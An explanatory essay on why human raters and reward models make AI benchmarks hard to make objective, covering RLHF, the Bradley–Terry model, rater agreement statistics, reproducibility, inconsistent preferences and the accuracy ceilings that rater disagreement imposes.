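# How reliance on human raters and reward models makes objective AI benchmarks hard to build

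## Where human judgement enters training and testing

A program can mark an arithmetic answer. When a language model, an AI system that produces text, answers "17 × 24", the program compares the output with 408 and records right or wrong. It will give the same output the same mark next year on a different machine. But if two models each write a letter of advice to someone who is thinking of leaving a steady job, there is no correct letter for a program to compare them with. A person has to read both and pick the better one, and another reader may well pick the other.

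Much of what people want from AI systems, such as a well-written letter, can't be checked against a single correct answer the way a sum can. Developers therefore train many systems on people's choices between outputs, then ask people to judge whether the training worked. People who score or compare outputs are called raters, and the group of raters behind a given result is its panel.

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and testing, a metric, and a public leaderboard. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a wider definition, in which the test can include interactions with people. When the test data come with recorded answers, the metric measures the gap between the model's output and the recorded answer for each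 item, and the score is the average of those gaps.

The letters have no recorded answer. In such cases, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), an evaluator, human or machine, typically has to apply the criterion to each output. In a human-judged benchmark, a person replaces the metric and the recorded answer, so the score also depends on who that person is.

### What "objective" can mean

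People who call a benchmark objective may mean that a second run gives the same result, that the result does not depend on which raters took part, or that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, which is called validity. A benchmark can have one of these properties and lack the others.

If a single rater marks all the letters of advice and always prefers the shorter one, the result is perfectly repeatable but changes when someone else does the marking. When every available rater favours confident prose, any panel will return the same ranking. The result is then repeatable and doesn't depend on the panel, but a benchmark labelled "good advice" has measured confidence.

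The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats faithfulness to facts and freedom from personal bias as separate conceptions of objectivity, and adds that objectivity comes in degrees. One of its examples is a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes a practical check, a prompt for rating from 1 to 5 whether different qualified people would give the same answer to a test question regardless of their personal views. Raters are still not interchangeable on questions that score high on this scale. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system on a task with right answers, and those who disliked AI caught more of its mistakes than those who liked it.

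Validity takes more argument than the other two properties. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. Even inferring performance on new items of the same kind from a test score requires assumptions. The inference is safe if the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A human-judged benchmark also samples raters, and it seems reasonable to set similar conditions for them, namely that they did not help shape the models they judge, that they resemble the people whose opinion matters, and that there are more than a handful of them.

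### From comparisons to a trained model

Much of the human judgement in AI training enters through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward. Ordinarily, a designer writes the rule that sets the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in RLHF, a person instead defines the objective and refines it during training.

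Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to all sorts of instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT model. Their procedure is convenient to follow from start to finish.

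OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. The team trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, to imitate those answers. The model then produced several outputs for each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields a preference label, which records the output the rater put first.

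People cannot supply a judgement for every step of training. Christiano and colleagues reckoned that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the developers fit a reward model to the labels: a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, high if it predicts that raters would like the output. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

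training reward = reward-model score − β × log(probability of the output under the new model ÷ its probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, which is intended to limit overoptimisation. Overoptimisation occurs when a model is trained so heavily on a stand-in score that the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

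Finally, raters compared the trained model with other models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model and fitting a new reward model to them.

Human judgement enters through raters' work during training, through the reward model, and through ratings at the final test. The trained model depends partly on the choices of the raters who watch and label during training, so another team using identical code but a different panel would probably get a somewhat different model. The reward model gives the same output the same score whoever runs it, but that score still reflects the preferences of the panel whose judgements were used to build it. At the final test, the raters' verdict is itself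 the result, so changing the panel can change the score even if the model stays the same.

Human judgement affects training more deeply when people give feedback while the machine is learning. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per choice while the agent (the program learning to act) kept practising. Their answers changed the reward, the reward changed the agent's behaviour, and the behaviour changed which clips they saw next. Saving the labels therefore does not fully preserve the experiment, because a different answer early on would have led to different clips later. The researchers also ran a version with a simulated teacher, a program that instantly compares the two clips using a known reward. Anyone can rerun that version without hiring people, but only on tasks where the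 reward has already been specified.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of contractors, researchers and OpenAI's customers. The 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and the customers supplied most of the prompts. Different instructions might have produced a different model, even with the same contractors.

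### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference labels say which output won, while a reward model has to give each output a number. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 raises this to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

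Training penalises the reward model more when it gave a lower probability to the rater's actual choice. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the model scores A one point higher than B, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater picks A and about 1.31 when the rater picks B. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all the labels.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two separately fitted reward models are not comparable. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

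The formula also predicts near-unanimity when the gap is large, but real raters make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the formula predicts 71% instead of 73% for a gap of 1, and never more than 95% for any gap.

A harder problem is that the formula ignores who the rater is. Suppose A wins 73% of comparisons. Each rater might find the choice close and lean towards A, or 73% of raters might firmly prefer A while the other 27% just as firmly prefer B. The score gap is 1 in both cases. The labels may not show which case is true, because in the InstructGPT data, for example, most comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor to keep costs down. Finding out requires giving the same pairs to several raters and checking how often they agree.

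### How far raters agree

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 pairs of letters.

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. That overstates things, because two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as:

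kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement can be calculated from the totals. Rater 1 picks A 50% of the time and rater 2 picks A 60% of the time, so if they chose independently, they would both pick A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and both pick B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each side of a pair won half the time, the roughly 73% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors would give a kappa of about 0.46.

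Kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both labelled every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with numerical scales, where it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). For the table above, alpha is also 0.40.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls scores for agreement between raters generally acceptable above 0.6 and strong above 0.8. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that such thresholds are not universally accepted and cites researchers who find them too rigid for subjective tasks.

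The coefficients can also mislead when one label dominates. Imagine that two raters check 100 outputs for harmful content. They both mark 91 as harmless and one as harmful, and they disagree on the other eight, with each rater marking four of those as harmful. They agree on 92% of the outputs, far more than in the first table. But each rater says "harmless" 95% of the time, so they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, and kappa is only 0.16. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the plain percentage beside kappa and alpha because lopsided labels are common in safety testing.

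All of these numbers measure reliability, the consistency of ratings across raters or across time, but they do not directly measure validity. Two raters who always pick the longer letter have a kappa of 1. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, as can a shared bias within a uniform group of experts, and that tight deadlines may do so by encouraging superficial judgements. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it may come from careless raters or from a question on which thoughtful people differ.

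*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, because a benchmark can give the same score repeatedly and still miss much of what it was meant to cover. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, human-judged or not, and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

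### Repeatability and reproducibility

Agreement within one panel of raters does not show that a second panel would reach the same result. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) brings two relevant terms into AI research from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements match when the same people repeat them with the same procedure and equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they match when some of those conditions change, such as the people, the place or the equipment.

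Belz illustrates this with a torc, an ancient neck ring, in the British Museum. In 2021, one person weighed it twice on the same pocket scales and got 87.47 and 87.37 grams. On bench scales, the same person got 88.1 grams both times. The earliest recorded weight is 92 grams, and most of the difference from the later weights probably comes from a cleaning in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion. The recorded conditions explain most of the spread, which would otherwise look like noise.

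Ratings are repeatable if the same raters would judge the same letters the same way next week. They are reproducible if a fresh panel, perhaps one hired by another laboratory, would reach the same result. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline. If a panel disagrees with its own earlier answers, part of the gap between two panels comes from that inconsistency rather than from who the raters are.

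*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found conflicting meanings of "reproducibility", "replicability" and similar words in the AI literature, and proposed the plainer phrases "reproducibility under same conditions" and "reproducibility under varied conditions".

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, classified 257 papers and found that the share dealing with reproducibility rose from 1.7% in 1981–2021 to 15% in 2022–2024. They also found that the author checklists of two major research venues, ACL and NeurIPS, include items on reproducibility and human evaluation but none on whether a test measures the ability it names.

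### Checkable tasks and what they leave out

A checkable task can be marked by a program or against a fixed answer, so it needs no human rater, and the same output gets the same score whoever marks it. Developers now train models directly on such tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on verifiable rewards as the newest branch of the work that follows a model's initial training, alongside older preference-based methods.

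Scores can vary even when they are computed automatically against recorded answers. Belz collected eight such scores for one program that grades essays by language learners. They ranged from 0.680 to 0.732, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of about 3.8% after correction for the small sample. Differences in software environment and test procedure accounted for part of the spread. Recorded answers can also contain human errors, and people still have to decide which questions belong in the test. But a careful team can identify a software version and keep it constant, which is much harder to do with a person's taste.

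The larger problem is that automatic metrics cover only some of what people ask models to do. In the InstructGPT data, classification and question answering, which these metrics handle well, made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Those shares predate ChatGPT's release and have surely shifted, but people still ask for stories, rewrites and advice. Lambert says that preference training is largely about style and about subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. It is similarly hard to quantify whether the letter to the unhappy employee is tactful or suits its reader.

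## What a human rating measures

Suppose a rater reads two letters of advice and marks letter A as the better one. The preference label records only that this person chose A on this occasion. She may have meant to click B, or been tired after rating ninety other pairs. She may like A because it is blunt, while another reader would prefer B because it is kind. She may have taken "better" to mean "more likely to lead to a decision", while the next rater took it to mean "more comforting". Or she may have had no preference and picked A because the form required an answer.

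Each of these calls for a different remedy, but all four produce the same label, so the label alone doesn't show which remedy is needed. Having several people judge the same pair mostly cancels out slips. When raters differ in taste, adding more of them only shows more precisely how common each taste is. Different readings of a word call for better instructions. If a rater answered without having an opinion, there is no preference to recover.

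Researchers therefore look for patterns across many labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into those that come from the data (such as an ambiguous text), the task (such as an unclear question or a clumsy interface) and the rater. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples of rater disagreement from each of two preference datasets. Many of the disagreements were about length, layout or personal taste. Raters also disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, and about which of two refusals was better. These are mostly differences in what people want, so more careful raters would still have them.

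### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that AI developers should check whether people's answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them, and that developers have skipped this step. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later research found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

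The paper sorts raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms while answering, and it can differ the next time. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the process, such as a rater not reading the output. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, although it may not be fully settled. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. Each row shows one rater's scores for the same chatbot response on separate occasions.

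| Type | Response | Scores | Cases out of 44 | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A noncommittal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The user's own question, repeated back | 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen raters |
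| Genuine but unsettled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell the types apart. A rater can judge the same item again later, a reworded version of it, the same pair in the opposite order, or several items that involve the same value. In the first three tests, the rater's score is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. On a 100-point scale, two answers within about 15 points of each other count as the same. None of these tests detects whether raters interpret a criterion differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass all four. Detecting such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

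The authors then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, raters gave scores at least 15 points apart on 136 of 683 pairs of near-duplicates, or 20%. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the authors sorted those pairs by hand into the four types. The share of each type does not show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample included only inconsistent ratings. The authors also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, a result that this rule made very likely.

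The other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in it, three of which they considered equivalent in meaning. On the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. On the other four pairs, where one prompt was arguably worse, raters scored the milder prompt clearly higher 8% of the time. These results come from only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompt was worse.

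Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Their appendix supports smaller effects. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and compared the majority labels with those from the full pool. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two. The 13-point shift is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves (13.19 points). If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one moves the pool's average by about 6.6 points.

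How far these numbers generalise also depends on how the prompts were chosen and how inconsistency was measured. Li and colleagues deliberately over-sampled borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift is enough to change a majority. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts rated by the same person. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will look less consistent than one who marks the whole theme as dangerous. This may partly explain why the paper found that consistent raters were also stricter (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating).

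Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and the type of content. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent, so a developer cannot screen for it in advance. They concede that many rating tasks plausibly measure stable preferences, particularly when two responses clearly differ in quality. Their concern is with judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and the like. They leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

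*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters are not firmly committed to many of their choices. In its experiment, fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer about Venus and then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it had its facts wrong. Missing a swap does not necessarily mean the rater had no preference, since the page did not show the two responses side by side and some explanations still referred to the response originally chosen. Knowing how often participants would make the same choice again would be more informative.

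### Disagreement among experts

Trained experts can also disagree widely when they rate AI responses. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. The psychiatrists used a detailed five-point rubric with eight criteria and had a 90-minute session beforehand to align their standards. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the criteria. Values below 0.40 are considered poor under guidelines for this measure. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those concerning ADHD.

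The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", and the interviews showed that two psychiatrists had judged this by different standards. One gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2. The other only required the response to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the other gave a 4.

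The two psychiatrists seem to interpret one word differently, which a clearer rubric could fix. They also seem to disagree about the proper role of AI in mental health care, as Jafari and colleagues say. Requiring an explicit reminder in the rubric would increase agreement, but whoever added that requirement would be choosing one psychiatrist's view over the other's. Averaging the two scores doesn't resolve the disagreement, since a 3 matches neither expert's standard.

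Agreement among experts also depends on what they are judging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median agreement coefficient among three experts was 0.53 for empathy and 0.28 for fluency, even though fluency might seem easier to judge.

### Early agreement figures, and who does the rating

Developers published some figures on rater agreement when they first trained language models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs, where guessing would give 25%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced the training labels agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points). A separate group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the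 screening test, agreed on 77.3% (±1.3). The contractors' figure is much higher than the 60% in the 2019 paper, but after correction for chance the two are almost equal, at about 0.45 and 0.47.

Later figures for agreement between raters vary with the question. The raters for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless.

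Two groups of raters can rank the same translations very differently. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from a 2020 machine translation competition alongside human translations. For Chinese to English, 70 crowdworkers and six professional translators scored ten sets of translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers ranked a machine system called THUNLP first and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second, and THUNLP seventh.

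The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers one, so some of the difference may be noise. But the pattern recurs in the other language pair, English to German, where linguists wrote one of the translations as a deliberately free paraphrase. It ranked last of ten in the competition's own ratings, fifth with the crowdworkers, and third with the professionals, who placed it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

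Professionals also differ from one another. Another six translators marked individual errors in the Chinese-to-English texts, with five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. The most lenient averaged 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, although the two rated different sets of documents.

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a later paper, supports this. It compared the competition's raters with better-qualified raters who followed an almost identical protocol. The competition's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and found 0.65 errors, while the better-qualified raters spent about two and a half minutes and found 3.34. The paper concludes that the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of method. A reader who spends 34 seconds on a segment probably misses some errors, though a longer list of errors is not necessarily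 more accurate, since strict raters can mark harmless things.

### Whether to keep disagreement or remove it

Developers usually combine several ratings into one label or average. Li and colleagues object that this discards information about how different people see harm. Their data give this view some support. Tailoring safety models to individual raters improved predictions of those raters' judgements, which could not happen if the disagreement were purely random. Part of the improvement may come from learning which raters tend to give high scores. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

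*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from Malaysia. A Malaysian asked when the country became independent might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would lose one of them. In the study, three participants judged each of 107 prompts and could accept as many of its three responses as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

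That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some of them show a coherent local or practical view behind a response that the single-winner method would drop.

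*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It assumes that each comparison has one true preference, but as a statistical convenience and not as the only correct answer. Its method alternates between estimating that preference and estimating each rater's reliability until both estimates settle. Pairs on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, so a 5–0 vote outweighs a 3–2 vote. The paper reports better-aligned models than standard methods produce.

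This works well if the minority is careless. But the method measures reliability by how well a rater matches the estimated preference, which comes from the raters' votes. A rater who consistently prefers short answers will tend to look unreliable if most others prefer long ones. Repeating some items would help separate careless raters from those with a minority preference. A dissenter who gives the same answer a month later has a minority preference, while one who changes their answer probably made a mistake or had no firm view.

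### The ceiling on predicting one rater's choice

Disagreement also limits the score that any predictor of human judgements can reach, including a reward model. Take a pair of outputs and let q be the share of possible raters who prefer the more popular one. Two raters chosen at random agree if they both prefer it or both prefer the other:

chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Given the exact value of q, a predictor's best strategy is to always choose the popular output, which matches a random rater's choice with probability q.

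Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. If every pair is equally contested and each rater picks the more popular option with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, which gives q ≈ 0.84. A perfect predictor would be right about 84% of the time. But raters could also agree on 73% of pairs if they were unanimous on 46% and evenly split on the other 54%, because 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. A perfect predictor would then be right on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 73% overall.

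Every other mixture falls between these two figures. On a moderately contested pair, the predictor beats a second rater because it always picks the majority's choice, while the second rater sometimes doesn't. On a unanimous pair or an even split, it has no advantage. The table shows the same calculation for other agreement figures, each taken as the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree.

| Source of the agreement figure | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
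|---|---|---|
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 73% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, separate raters | 77% | 77–87% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |

Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some of their raters and tested them on the choices of others. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the other raters 69.6% of the time. An accuracy of 72.4% is nearly perfect if the ceiling is 73%, but leaves plenty of room for improvement if the ceiling is 84%. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which ceiling is correct.

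Several labels on the same pair can show whether raters disagree to the same degree on every pair, or agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would be expected to rise to about 78% if all pairs were equally contested, and not to rise at all if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split. So the ceiling on how often a model could match a rater's choice for those summaries was probably near the top of its possible range, assuming that the researchers and the raters had similar tastes.

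The ceiling applies to a predictor that sees only the two outputs. A predictor that also knows who is judging can exceed it when people disagree because of stable tastes, but not when they disagree because of slips or passing moods.

### The ceiling on matching an average score

Many benchmarks average several numerical ratings of each output, which reduces the noise. How much it does so depends on the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variation that comes from real differences between items. If that share is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

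R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging k ratings divides the variance of the rating noise by k and leaves the differences between items unchanged. For the three psychiatrists, the reliability of a single rater over all criteria together was 0.269. The formula gives 3 × 0.269 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.269) ≈ 0.525 for the average of three, the value Jafari and colleagues report.

Even a model that predicted each item's true average exactly would not correlate perfectly with a real panel, because the panel's average still contains noise. The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach is the square root of R. If the panel's score is the true average plus independent noise, its covariance with the true average equals the variance of the true average. Dividing that covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, √(variance of the true average ÷ variance of the panel's scores), and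 the ratio under the root is R.

For the psychiatrists this comes to about 0.72. The real ceiling is somewhat higher, because their reliability figure also counts a rater's general strictness as error, and strictness that lowers every score equally doesn't affect a correlation.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the reliability of the mean rating, R, is about 0.54, so the ceiling on a model's correlation with it is about 0.74. The tested model reached a correlation of 0.26, so rating noise explains only a small part of its poor result. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent limit and adds that a model close to it has little room for real improvement, even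 if its correlation is well below 1.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes the same number of ratings for every item and similar noise throughout. Real datasets rarely look like that. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions by estimating the noise item by item:

ceiling = √((V − N) ÷ V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. N is the average, across items, of each item's rating variance divided by its number of ratings. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

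The square of this ceiling should also predict the correlation between ratings from two similar panels. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters of four datasets in half. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80 for one set of speech clips, and 0.26 and 0.30 for another. Cumlin also used the ceiling to diagnose a model that predicts speech quality. The model's correlation with raters was 0.87 over a whole dataset, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70, so both the model and the ratings were weaker.

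Ceilings also fall when the items are too alike, even if the raters are equally careful. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions, and single-rater reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of five criteria. On the fifth it was 0.03, apparently because the simulated clients resisted so little that the experts had almost nothing to judge. For the other four, the paper reports reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings, but only as descriptive figures, because each session had eight to ten raters. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-rater figures gives 0.69 to 0.76 for nine raters.

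The same effect may partly explain why *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 ratings per response, found that scores from AI models matched people's ratings less well when the responses were similar in quality. Even a perfect model's scores would have matched the ratings less well when there was little real difference between the responses.

All these formulas assume that the raters' errors are independent. If they are, adding raters brings the average closer to what that kind of rater thinks, which may differ from what another kind thinks. A thousand crowdworkers might well still have preferred THUNLP to the human translation. Averaging also doesn't remove an influence that pushes everyone the same way. In PluriHarms, 91 people rated both versions of the nuclear reactor request, and the average harm rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other.

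## Reward models and the tests used to rank them

During training, a panel's judgements affect the language model only through the reward model. Any information in those judgements that is lost when developers fit the reward model is therefore also missing from the language model's training.

### Fitting one score to many raters

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. When many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them prefers output A, averaging the Bradley–Terry loss over their labels gives the cross-entropy:

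loss = −p × log P − (1 − p) × log(1 − P)

P is the probability that A wins under the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is lowest when P equals p, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the assumptions behind this loss: preferences are consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; a single number determines them; and it doesn't matter which rater supplied a label. Real data often violate these assumptions.

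Suppose 60% of a panel likes blunt letters of advice and 40% likes kind ones, and each rater picks the letter in their favoured style 95% of the time. Fitting one model to each group, and then one to everybody, gives these results:

| Labels used | Share choosing the blunt letter | Fitted score gap (blunt minus kind) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt group only | 95% | +2.94 |
| Kind group only | 5% | −2.94 |
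| Both groups pooled | 59% | +0.36 |

The pooled model represents a reader who finds the choice close and slightly prefers the blunt letter, but no one on the panel judges the letters that way.

Training can turn this slight lean into a near-uniform style. Under the InstructGPT drift penalty, the optimal model's probability for each output is its starting probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(score ÷ β). If the language model starts out writing both letters equally often and β is 0.1, it would end up writing the blunt one about 38 times as often as the kind one, so the 40% who wanted the kind letter would get it less than 3% of the time.

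With more than two outputs, pooling can even rank the majority's favourite second. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of hidden context, which is anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They proved that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to each alternative.

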